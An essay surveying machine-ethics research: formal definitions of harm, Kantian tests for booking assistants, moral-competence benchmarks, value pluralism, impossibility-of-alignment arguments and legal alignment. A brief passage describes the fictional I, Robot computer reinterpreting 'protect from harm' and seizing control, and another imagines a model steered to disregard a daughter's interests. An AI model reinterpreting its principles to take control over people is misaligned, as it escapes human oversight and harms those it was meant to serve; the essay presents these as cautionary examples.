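At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A hospital that changes treatment whenever the change helps at least as many patients as it harms could therefore start giving strong antibiotics and then switch to weak ones. But between two thirds and five sixths of its patients would then be worse off than with no treatment.

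Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utilities instead, which cannot rank options in a circle. On the scale above, the three options tie, and on a scale where only death matters, both antibiotics beat no treatment. But average survival is also the same for treatments 1 and 2, so this approach loses the distinction Richens and colleagues wanted to make between them.

The circle depends partly on counting how many patients are worse off without considering how much worse, and partly on replacing the default after each trial. If the default is fixed, Richens and colleagues' *V* gives each treatment a single number, so the treatments can be ranked without a circle. The hospital would then have to decide whether to keep "no treatment" as the default permanently, even after everyone had come to believe that patients were owed treatment.

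Other researchers have kept the default and adapted the method to their own problems. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), software that advises human experts does harm when an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with its help, and the user limits how often this may happen. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) similarly measures how harmful an AI system believes its own decision to be, relative to a baseline decision. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm by comparing pairs of actions, and notes that an action that is better on average can still leave many individuals worse off. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) says a reference policy is needed because "harm is inherently relative", and suggests that clinics and governments often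 have a status quo to modify.

Measuring harm against the status quo is convenient in a clinic, where patients rarely dispute what they were entitled to before treatment. It is more contentious in the stream example, where a baseline of current use favours Farm A and a baseline of equal shares favours Farm B.

A machine that serves many people must also combine their losses. Beckers and colleagues describe two policies that each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. Under one policy the victims are random, and under the other they all belong to a poor minority. The total harm is equal, but most people would judge the policies very differently.

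People also object to singling out a victim. Suppose one policy is certain to harm a particular person, while another gives each of 1,000 people a one-in-1,000 chance of the same harm. Both have an expected harm of one unit. Some researchers have proposed weighting the probabilities as people do in practice. If people treat a chance of 0.001 as 0.005, the second policy scores 5 and looks worse, but if they ignore such small chances, it scores 0 and looks harmless. Psychologists have found people doing both, so a designer would still have to decide which habit to copy, if either.

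### Principles that lead to factual questions

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, think that machines should not get their ethics by copying people. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from Twitter users and was soon repeating their racist and misogynistic remarks. Even with cleaner data, the fact that people behave in some way would not imply that they ought to.

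Kim and colleagues propose that designers start with independently justified ethical principles and write them in a formal logic that can express what is possible and what is true of everyone. The machine has *action plans* of the form "if the facts are such-and-such, do *A*". Applying a principle to a plan yields a *test proposition*, a statement about the world that must be true for the plan to count as ethical. They use machine learning only to find out whether that statement is true. Their three kinds of principle concern generalization, autonomy and utility. They briefly explain why they find them reasonable, but do not try to defend them in full.

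A booking assistant shows how the generalization principle might work. Its plan is "if the user hasn't decided where to eat, hold tables at three restaurants and cancel two later". Kant's idea, roughly, is that a plan is acceptable only if it would still achieve its purpose when everyone with the same reasons followed it. The test proposition is therefore

*If every assistant with an undecided user held three tables, holding tables would still get the user a seat.*

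This is probably false, because restaurants would demand deposits or stop taking bookings. Data on cancellations could help settle the matter, and nobody would have to use the data to decide what is right.

A human diner can only imagine everyone following the same plan, since other diners will do as they like. But every copy of an assistant on several million phones really will follow the same plan, so imagining this is closer to predicting what will happen. Kantian tests may therefore suit widely used software better than they suit individual people.

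The verdict depends, however, on how one describes the plan (Kant's term for the plan is the *maxim*). Suppose the assistant's plan is "if the user hasn't decided, her surname has eleven letters and it is the second Tuesday in March, hold three tables". This plan passes because so few people meet the conditions that restaurants would be barely affected if all of them did it. Other descriptions make innocent plans fail. There is nothing wrong with going to dinner, but "if the user is free on Saturday, take her to the Italian place at eight" fails because it could not succeed if everyone who was free did the same.

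One remedy is to include in the plan only the conditions that are part of the reason for acting. The surname is not part of why the assistant holds three tables, so it does not belong in the plan. The diner's real plan is probably to go somewhere pleasant that has room, and everyone could follow that. This is a good rule for an honest person who can examine her own reasons, but a program may have no reasons apart from those its designers wrote down, and a designer who wants the plan to pass can write down convenient ones.

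The division between principles and facts also works best when the test proposition contains only factual words. Whether restaurants would stop taking bookings is a factual question. If the proposition were "nobody affected by this contract agreed under coercion", the part of the system that judges its truth would have to decide whether Hale's hungry worker, who takes a bad job because he has to eat, is coerced. A system that learned to recognize coercion from how people use the word would still get part of its ethics from them.

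### Calculating how wrong an act seems

A machine could also try to calculate how wrong an act seems to people. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) turns the theory that people see wrongdoing as an agent damaging a vulnerable patient into equations:

*S* = *f*(*P*, *H*, *u*)

*W* = *g*(*A*, *S*, *v*)

*A* is how intentional the agent's act seems, *P* how vulnerable the patient seems, *H* how far the act seems to cause harm, *S* the suffering, and *W* how wrong the whole thing seems. The terms *u* and *v* stand for other influences.

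Suppose, for illustration, that each function multiplies its main inputs. A neighbour who sees the woman cleaning her bathroom with the flag thinks she did it on purpose (*A* = 1), that the nation is fragile (*P* = 0.8) and that such acts weaken it (*H* = 0.5). He gets *S* = 0.4 and *W* = 0.4. Another neighbour agrees that she did it on purpose but thinks that a nation cannot suffer, so for him *P*, *S* and *W* are all zero. The neighbours disagree because they put different values into the same functions.

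The full model has extra links. How people see the agent affects how they see the patient, and vice versa, while visible suffering changes how intentional the act seems. A program therefore cannot simply work forward from the inputs to the verdict. But the links make the model more faithful to human judgement, since people who see a child crying seem quick to suspect that somebody hit her on purpose.

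A company could use a model like this to predict whether an advertisement will offend people in a certain country. But *W* measures how wrong an act seems to somebody, and its value differs between the two neighbours. A system deciding whether the woman may use her flag as a rag would still need a rule for choosing whose value to act on.

### Rigid and flexible words

Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that the difficulty starts with the wording of moral principles. To apply even a good principle, a machine must interpret words such as "harm" and "autonomy". He sees three ways to have a machine interpret such words and thinks each goes wrong.

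Designers could give harm a fixed definition, such as any physical damage to someone who is not attacking anybody. A medical robot forbidden to cause harm in that sense could not give chest compressions that might crack a rib. Arvan's own example is from the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot rescues a detective from a car crash and leaves a child to die because the child's chance of survival was slightly lower. He thinks any fixed definition would sometimes give results that most people would reject, because human moral language is not strict.

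If the machine is free to interpret the words itself, it may choose a meaning that nobody intended. The film's central computer decides that protecting people from harm means protecting humanity as a whole, and orders a robot army to take control. Even well-meaning experts interpret principles differently. For example, Kant's rule against treating people merely as means might require their actual consent, their possible consent, or terms they would rationally accept from an impartial standpoint.

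A machine could learn the meanings from human behaviour, but people lie, steal and kill, and a machine with superior abilities might do these things more effectively.

The three difficulties also arise for the formal definitions of harm, though scenes from films are not evidence about real machines. A dispatcher with a rigid default of current use could not divert a few buckets of water from Farm A to a burning barn without permission. One that could pick whatever default seemed fair might pick one that justified what it already planned to do. One that learned the default from the farmers' past conduct would also learn from their misconduct, such as the night one farmer's grandfather blocked the channel.

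Arvan thinks people escape the problem through "mental time-travel", in which they imagine different pasts and futures and negotiate what a principle should mean in the case at hand. He expects machines with greater processing power to do this more reliably than people, and by standards that people accept. This plausibly explains how neighbours come to agree that a cracked rib is not the kind of harm they meant. But the result of a negotiation depends on who takes part and what each can refuse, as Harman's example of the villages showed. More processing power would help a machine predict how the people downstream would react to the tanners' waste, but it would not help the machine decide whether their reaction should count.

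### Asking language models for the inputs

Large language models offer a different way to handle flexible words such as "harm". They have learned from human writing, so they can discuss whether a cracked rib counts as harm without a definition. A designer might therefore hope to give a model the facts of a case and have it list the parties, their interests and a suitable default.

Most published tests would not show whether a model can do this. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate models' moral competence. Almost all of them used scenarios in which the morally relevant features were already pointed out. By their assessment, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find what mattered. More than half used artificial dilemmas such as trolley problems, and only a fifth used real cases.

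The difference is important for the reciprocity test. "A tannery pollutes a village's drinking water without the villagers' consent" names the parties, the interest and the missing consent, and leaves the model little to do except agree that this is wrong. A system that ran the tannery would see pump readings, invoices and e-mails about delivery dates, and perhaps none of them would mention a village. A model could get full marks on the sentence and never notice the villagers in the e-mails. (It might also have seen the sentence in training. The survey found that 66 of the papers used fixed sets of cases, which newer models may have read.)

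Three quarters of the papers scored models by comparing their answers with a reference answer, such as one from paid annotators or experts. If the annotators all come from the town, a model that defends the valley's parental veto will lose marks, even though reasonable people may disagree about the veto. Only ten papers instead assessed whether a verdict was within reasonable bounds. Almost all the theoretical frameworks came from Western philosophy and psychology. The rare exceptions included one paper that drew on ancient Sanskrit moral tales and another that drew on traditional Chinese culture and contemporary norms. A high score on most of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model would describe the interests of people in the valley as those people see them.

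The survey is about the tests, so it does not show that models lack these abilities. Snoswell and colleagues believe that models understand morality considerably better than they behave. Their search ended in July 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models. But when reasonable people disagree about a question, a more capable model does not make the test's reference answer correct.

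They recommend more attention to *steerability*, meaning how well a model can adjust its moral outlook when instructed to. Thirteen of the papers tested this. A test with parameters needs this ability because the operator must be able to tell the model that parents count as parties in one place and not in another. Steerability is also risky, since a father who wants to marry off an unwilling daughter could tell the model that she doesn't count. Somebody would have to decide which instructions the model should refuse, which would fix some of the inputs for everyone.

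A model could also ask questions before it answers, but only three of the papers tested whether models recognize that they need more information. A model running the tannery might do a great deal of good by asking who drinks the water downstream of the border. If the operator replied that foreigners don't count, the model would need a further reason to object.

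## AI ethics that starts from moral disagreement

A company could build that further reason into its model, but operators who think foreigners don't count never agreed to it. Gabriel (2020) discusses disagreements like this one in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Reasonable people disagree about value, and he thinks that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not persuade everyone else of it by evidence and reason alone. Building AI around a single doctrine would therefore impose values on people who reject them, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination. He wants designers to look instead for principles that people with different moralities can accept as fair.

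His argument applies to a true doctrine as much as to a false one, so it does not depend on relativism. It also seems to apply to the reciprocity test, because someone has to choose the test's baseline and list of parties, and others will reject those choices.

### Whether the test forbids its own installation

Suppose a company programs the dispatcher with a reciprocity test and puts it in charge of the gates on the stream. The owner of Farm A rejects the dispatcher's baseline and never agreed to its installation. Štěpán's first criterion requires the consent of all interested parties, so installing the dispatcher looks like an imposition on the owner. If the dispatcher applied the test to its own installation, the result would have to be that it should not be running the gates.

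A defender of the test can deny that the installation sets back any interest she is entitled to protect. People have no general right to have other people's tools follow their morality. A vegetarian isn't wronged when someone else publishes an app full of meat recipes, and anyone who dislikes an assistant's values can use a different assistant. This is a good answer for personal assistants but a poor one for the dispatcher, because Farm A can't get its water from another stream.

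The defender can also point out that somebody has to set the gates, and that an official, a rota or an elected committee would also divide the water in a way one farm rejects. If the lack of unanimous consent rules out the dispatcher, it rules out every alternative too, including the fair procedures Gabriel prefers. So the test does no worse here than its rivals, but as with the driverless cars, it cannot rank options that all fail it. Both farmers would probably accept some arbiter rather than fight over the gates every night, but they would not accept the same one, and reciprocity does not determine who may decide for people who disagree.

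Perhaps the best answer is to separate whether a test is correct from who may enforce it. A hygiene inspector can be right about a kitchen and still need permission to enter it. Likewise, the test could be correct about what the farms do to each other even if the company had no right to install it. Anyone who gives this answer can keep the test as a theory of right and wrong, but must concede Gabriel's point, which was about what people may build into AI.

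There is some evidence that people judge how a machine is programmed separately from what it does. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 US adults about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless someone diverts it towards one. Each participant judged one of four agents.

| Agent judged | Diverting is permissible | Agent should divert |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
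| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants also judged whether the engineers may, and should, program the robot to divert the train. They judged the repairman and the robot similarly, but judged the same robot more strictly once they read that engineers had programmed it. The gaps between the engineers and the repairman, about eight points on each question, are at the edge of statistical significance. The study covers one dilemma in one country and does not mention cultural disagreement. Still, it suggests that agreement on what a person may do in a situation does not settle what engineers may program a machine to do in the same situation.

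### Agreement for different reasons

Gabriel borrows John Rawls's idea of an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different doctrines accept the same principles for a limited subject, each for their own reasons. A couple in the town may oppose forced marriage because it violates a woman's freedom. A priest in the valley may oppose it because he believes a vow made under threat is void before God. The couple and the priest could all accept an automated marriage registry that refuses to register anyone who says no, while still disagreeing about parents, God and nearly everything else.

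Designers could look for such principles within each society. Gabriel sees some merit in this, and notes that critics of American parole algorithms have appealed to ideas of fairness already basic to the country's criminal justice system. But he doesn't think local principles are enough. Some oppressive practices have wide support, and only "a naive form of cultural relativism" would let whoever governs a territory decide how to use AI there. Decent societies can also conflict because each acts on its own idea of what is right. And AI, like the internet, may be hard to divide into national versions.

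He therefore asks whether there is a global consensus, and finds that human rights are the best candidate. Most people agree in practice that individuals deserve some protection from violence, whatever society they live in, and perhaps that they are entitled to food, shelter, health care and education. Writers have drawn on African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions to justify these rights. Some people accept them because they believe human life is sacred, others because they think the rights promote welfare.

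Human rights avoid one serious fault in Štěpán's account because every human being has them. The villagers downstream of the tannery have a claim to safe water even without an army, and so does a refugee whom no state protects. Human rights help less with dividing the stream, because both farms may have plenty to drink whether Farm A gets 70 units or 50. Gabriel describes a more general trade-off. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but rule out only certain acts, while rights to goods and services would give designers more guidance but have much less support. Human rights doctrine also deals mainly with what states owe individuals, so it is unclear what it requires of a booking assistant.

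Another possible source of consensus is the many ethical codes that companies, governments and other bodies have written for AI. Gabriel cites a review of 84 such documents by Anna Jobin and colleagues, who found that the codes converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The codes differed substantially, however, over what these principles mean and whom they apply to. More of them came from private industry than from any other source, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. Gabriel concludes that it may be too early to speak of a consensus.

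Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, is more hopeful. He found recurring themes such as fairness, safety and human dignity in a database of over 100 sets of AI principles, and he takes this as a sign that cultures are already making an ethics together. The evidence is thin, since it is his own reading of the database's keywords. He also says that fairness may come from equal rights in one tradition, social harmony in another and divine justice in a third, and these could require different things of a machine.

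Younas's proposal may be better than his evidence. He wants people from different traditions to work out principles together from the start, so that nobody has to translate a finished Western list for everyone else. People do sometimes invent something neither side had before. Families from the town and the valley might devise a ceremony at which parents say what they think of the match but cannot stop it. But before the traditions can meet on equal terms, as Younas wants, someone has to decide whether the valley's elders or its daughters will speak for it.

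### Learning values from behaviour

Designers could try to avoid choosing principles by having a system learn each society's values from what its members do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers specify a reward and the system learns which behaviour earns the most of it. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the system observes behaviour and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour the best choice. After watching a thousand weddings in the valley, the system might infer that couples there value their parents' approval.

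Gabriel mentions one difficulty, which is that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward that gives every action the same score fits any behaviour, since no other action would have scored higher. The valley's couples may ask for their parents' consent out of respect or because the parents control the land, and both explanations fit all thousand weddings. If the parents later got pensions and handed over the land, a system that had inferred respect as the reason would still require consent that nobody wanted any more.

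People's choices are also a poor guide to what is good for them or fair to others. Some want things that will hurt them, and some want to control how their neighbours live. People with few opportunities may learn to want little, like the daughter who accepts any husband her father picks. Designers would also have to decide whether to learn from the fathers, the daughters or everyone, and whether to leave out people they consider immoral. Gabriel says the question of what AI should be aligned with "simply returns in different guises".

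Learning is still useful. A model that has learned how families in the valley arrange weddings, and what happens to couples who elope, can give a couple much better advice than one that has learned only the law. It can use that information without treating every custom as right.

### Fair choices and votes

If people's existing values are an unreliable guide, designers could ask what people would choose under fair conditions. Gabriel adapts Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose principles without knowing their place in society or their own moral beliefs. He expects they would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they might insist on opportunities for human control and oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of this last principle would require AI to benefit the world's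 worst-off people as much as possible.

A devout person can easily ignore her wealth behind the veil of ignorance, but she may refuse to set aside her faith because she thinks it is the most important thing anyone could know when deciding how to live. To her, the veil may seem to require everyone to reason as an unbeliever. Gabriel could reply that an atheist must set aside his atheism too. That makes the procedure even-handed, but it doesn't give her a reason to take part.

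Voting draws on people's actual views. Gabriel values it partly because it can make principles legitimate, meaning that people have endorsed them and not only that a philosopher could justify them. But people still have to agree on who votes and whether states or individuals are represented. The villagers downstream would have no vote in the town's election. *Social choice theory*, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective decision, has also shown that no rule for ranking options can meet every reasonable-looking condition.

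### An impossibility argument

*Mission Impossible*, by Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), uses ideas from social choice theory to argue that no AI system can satisfy every moral group. They define *M*<sub>g</sub>(*c*, *a*) as 1 if group *g* finds action *a* acceptable in context *c*, and 0 if it does not. A policy π gives the probability π(*a* | *c*) of each action in each context. The policy is *universally aligned* if it never takes an action that any group rejects, or in symbols,

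if π(*a* | *c*) > 0, then *M*<sub>g</sub>(*c*, *a*) = 1 for every group *g*.

They assume that each group judges consistently, that one group accepts at least one action another rejects, and that the system may not avoid the problem by refusing to act. They conclude that no single policy can be aligned with every group.

This does not follow from the assumptions as stated. Suppose a couple asks an AI assistant to help them marry in secret.

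| Response | Town | Valley |
|---|---|---|
| Book the registry office | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Tell the parents | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| Explain the law and offer to help the couple talk to their parents | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The groups disagree about two responses, but a system that always gave the third would satisfy both. The argument needs the stronger assumption that in some context every possible action is unacceptable to somebody. Habib and colleagues do describe groups as irreconcilable in some contexts, which would be enough, but then the conclusion does little more than restate the assumption. Such contexts certainly exist. For example, if Farm A will accept no less than 70 units of water and Farm B no less than 50, a stream of 100 units can't satisfy both. The proof can't establish how common such contexts are, because that is an empirical question.

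Habib and colleagues suppose that there are *N* groups, each of which accepts only its own favourite action. They argue that a system maximizing overall welfare would choose each action with probability 1/*N*. With four groups, each would see the system do something unacceptable three quarters of the time, so the system would be misaligned with all of them. They attribute the equal probabilities to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but that theorem is about whether voters can gain by misreporting what they want. Every action pleases exactly one group, so total approval is the same whatever the system does. The equal probabilities come from wanting to treat the groups equally, which is a reasonable aim but different from maximizing welfare.

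The usual training method, which Habib and colleagues describe, would in fact tend to favour the larger group. People compare pairs of answers, and engineers fit a *reward model* that gives each answer a score *r*, such that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

If 60 per cent prefer A, the scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The engineers then train the system to earn a high score, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Suppose it began by choosing A and B equally often and β is 0.1. The best policy then chooses A with odds of *e*<sup>0.41/0.1</sup> to 1, or about 98 per cent of the time, so the 40 per cent who prefer B get their preferred answer in about one case in fifty.

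Their last result allows approval to come in degrees. Each group gives its favourite action a score of 1 and every other action a low score ε, and it accepts the policy if its average score is at least τ. If the system gives each favourite an equal chance, every group's average is

ε + (1 − ε)/*N*

which falls below τ when *N* is greater than (1 − ε)/(τ − ε). If τ is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, three groups are enough to leave everyone dissatisfied. If the groups mind each other's favourites less, so that ε is 0.45, it takes twelve.

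The calculation is right, and it shows how much a little tolerance helps. But it leaves out compromise, because it gives every action other than a group's favourite the same low score. If there were an option that everyone scored at 0.6, the system could choose it every time and satisfy any number of groups. Habib and colleagues also say that one group with a sharp preference is enough to make universal alignment impossible. That is too strong, because a host can please everyone at a dinner with one strict vegetarian if the other guests will eat vegetables.

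They cite a theorem by Amartya Sen that supports them better and does not require such extreme disagreement. Suppose there is one bottle of wine, and the resident who hates drinking lives next to someone who enjoys it. The resident would most like nobody to drink the wine, but would rather drink it himself than let his neighbour have it. The neighbour would most like the resident to drink it, since it might cheer him up, and would next prefer to drink it herself. If each person decides about their own drinking, "nobody drinks" beats "he drinks", and "she drinks" beats "nobody drinks". But both prefer "he drinks" to "she drinks", so the ranking is circular. To break the circle, a designer must either override the preference they share or stop letting each decide about their own drinking. Most liberals would discount preferences about other people's private habits, but the resident would object.

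Habib and colleagues' practical recommendations do not depend on the proofs. They suggest testing whether systems handle minority views badly or quietly follow a single group. They also want raters to be able to list every answer they find acceptable, or to veto some, because choosing the better of two answers does not show whether both were fine or both were terrible. In the secret wedding example, such lists would have revealed the third response.

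### Appropriate behaviour without a shared core

Some researchers would stop looking for common principles and have AI systems fit in with the many groups they deal with. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) think that alignment research too often assumes a hidden goal that all people share. They ask instead how people live together without one, and answer that groups have conventions about what is appropriate, along with courts, legislatures and other ways of handling conflict.

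Leibo and colleagues define a norm as a behaviour that people across a large group of strangers conventionally approve of, or whose opposite they conventionally disapprove of. People can state some norms, such as laws, but not others, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Leibo and colleagues suggest that people mostly decide what to do by completing a familiar pattern, much as a language model continues a text. An AI system could learn to do the same for each setting. For example, a comedy-writing assistant could swear, but a kindergarten teaching assistant could not. Each community could also customize its own system, so the town's assistant and the valley's would not have to agree on who counts as a party to a marriage.

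Leibo and colleagues follow Walzer in denying that people build the ethics of their culture on a shared human core. They point out that people resent breaches of purely local rules just as strongly as breaches of supposedly universal ones, and cannot easily tell which are which. That may be true, but a shared core could exist without people noticing it. In their later paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) accept that people absorb universally shared principles along with local ones, but still hold that people cannot tell them apart. Researchers can try to distinguish them by comparing many societies from the outside, as Curry and colleagues did.

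The later paper also rejects what it calls the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree. It recommends that designers fit AI systems to their context, let communities customize them, keep adapting them, and spread authority over them among many centres. These recommendations will appeal to anyone who worries about a few companies setting moral rules for the whole world.

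Bad customs are a difficulty for this approach. Leibo and colleagues admit in the earlier paper that people once considered slavery appropriate, and that appropriate behaviour is not always good. They hope that norms will serve "collective flourishing", but they say that a society can remain stable because of coercion or habit. A valley where daughters are too frightened to complain would have little open conflict to manage. If collective flourishing includes the daughters' flourishing, Leibo and colleagues can criticize the valley by that standard, but the fathers may dispute it.

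Community customization also requires deciding which community counts. A daughter belongs to her family and her village, and perhaps to a group of online friends who all refuse arranged marriages. If her father pays for the assistant on her phone, deciding who may customize it raises much the same question as deciding who may choose her husband.

### Law as a public standard

Communities already use law to decide what to do when their members disagree. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes designing AI systems to obey the law, even where it does not yet apply to machines. For example, an AI assistant advertising a house would not make claims that would be fraudulent if a person made them. People who will never agree about whether an act is right can often find out whether it is lawful. At least in democracies, legislators make the law in public,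 courts give reasons for their decisions, and citizens can vote to change the law.

Kolt and colleagues contrast this with the documents in which AI companies set out how their systems should behave, and object that companies write them largely without public input. The 2023 constitution for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. They say that its values conflicted and that it gave little guidance on resolving the conflicts, though this criticism may not apply to later versions. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command", but they think hard questions of priority remain.

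Law would help with the stream if a court had fixed the farms' shares. The dispatcher could then use those shares as its baseline, and the owner of Farm A could appeal to a judge if she thought them unfair. This seems better than using a number that only a programmer has seen. In many other cases the law leaves the moral question open. In *Laidlaw v. Organ*, for instance, the Supreme Court ruled that the merchant had no duty to share his news, but that did not make it decent of him to keep quiet. Kolt and colleagues accept this and present obedience to law as a minimum.

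It is not even clear which law an AI system should obey. It could follow the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, or where the people it affects live. Suppose a system on servers in a third country runs the tannery for its owners in the town. Under the town's law, it may owe nothing to the villagers across the border, but under the villagers' law it may have to stop the discharge. Choosing a jurisdiction can therefore determine who counts as a party. Kolt and colleagues suggest starting from the existing rules on conflicts between legal systems, and leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide.

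Perfect obedience to the law could also be harmful. People sometimes break the speed limit to get someone to hospital, and few of us would want a car that prevented this. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system clearly must not follow laws that support slavery, genocide or racial discrimination. But they see the danger in letting AI systems choose which laws to obey, and suggest universal human rights as one possible guide. Gabriel also turned to human rights when local principles of justice proved insufficient. Both approaches let societies set their own rules, but only within the limits of a standard that is supposed to hold everywhere.

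### Whether pluralism is neutral

That standard and the procedures around it are also open to the hidden-values objection. Gabriel's search for fair principles starts from the conviction that people are free and equal. The father who thinks he has the right to give his daughters away does not share that conviction, so the procedure is no more neutral towards him than a ban on forced marriage is. Gabriel also asks designers to respect the variety of *reasonable* beliefs, which requires somebody to judge which beliefs are reasonable.

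Tolerance has the same problem. Leibo and colleagues discuss a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. An AI system that takes the bakery's orders must either turn the couple away or accept an order the baker believes is wrong. Each side can call the other intolerant. In the 2025 paper, Leibo and colleagues concede that the institutions that let moralities coexist often depend on widely held procedural norms and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes. They regard these as practical principles that particular systems, such as liberal democracy, defend to protect pluralism, but someone who would give up civil peace for a godly society has no reason to accept them.

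Pluralists, like defenders of reciprocity, can drop the claim to neutrality and say only that their principles are fair. People also give up less under these principles than they would under a full moral doctrine. If a marriage registry refuses only forced marriages, a father loses the power to force his daughter to marry, but he can keep his religion and tell her what he thinks of her choice.

Universalists object instead that treating morality as contested is already a moral or metaethical position. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether slavery was wrong, and it replies that societies have held different views. Universalists would say that this reply is not neutral and misleads the user, much as a doctor would mislead a patient by saying that opinions differ on whether smoking causes cancer.

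The complaint has little force against Gabriel, who does not infer from disagreement that nobody is right, and who wants limits on how oppressive governments use AI. It is more serious for Leibo and colleagues. They mostly reject the distinction between fact and opinion, and hold that standards of evidence vary between cultures like other norms. But they also say that research supports their view of how people acquire norms. If standards of evidence are local, people with other standards have no reason to be persuaded by that research. Leibo and colleagues could reply that they judge a theory only by its usefulness, as they say in the earlier paper. They would then have to say what it should be useful for. Living together peacefully is an excellent aim, but not everybody puts it first.

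Leibo and colleagues compare deciding whether to assume that moral views converge to choosing an axiom in geometry, where one choice describes a plane and another a sphere. The comparison can support either side, because mathematicians may study whichever geometry they like, but a navigator who treats the ocean as flat will miss the port. Leibo and colleagues accept that the wrong geometry gives bad results, and say that researchers should study whether moral views converge.

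The universalist complaint doesn't establish any particular morality either. Even if slavery is wrong everywhere, we can't infer from that whether Farm A should get 70 units of water or 50. A sensible AI system could say that slavery was wrong and still explain the competing baselines for the stream without endorsing one. Its designers would have to decide which questions it should answer with a judgment and which with an explanation of the competing views, and they couldn't decide that just by counting how many people agree.

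Gabriel himself gives a reason not to rely on agreement. People in the past accepted serious injustices, and he thinks we may be making similar errors, so it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present morality. But an overlapping consensus reflects what people accept now. A machine guided by an overlapping consensus among the slave-trading nations of 1750 might well have permitted the slave trade. To call that an error, Gabriel needs some standard besides what people at the time accepted. That standard could be a truth that holds for everyone, or a commitment that those nations already had and failed to follow, such as a belief that all souls are equal before God. The second would be enough only for societies that had such a commitment.
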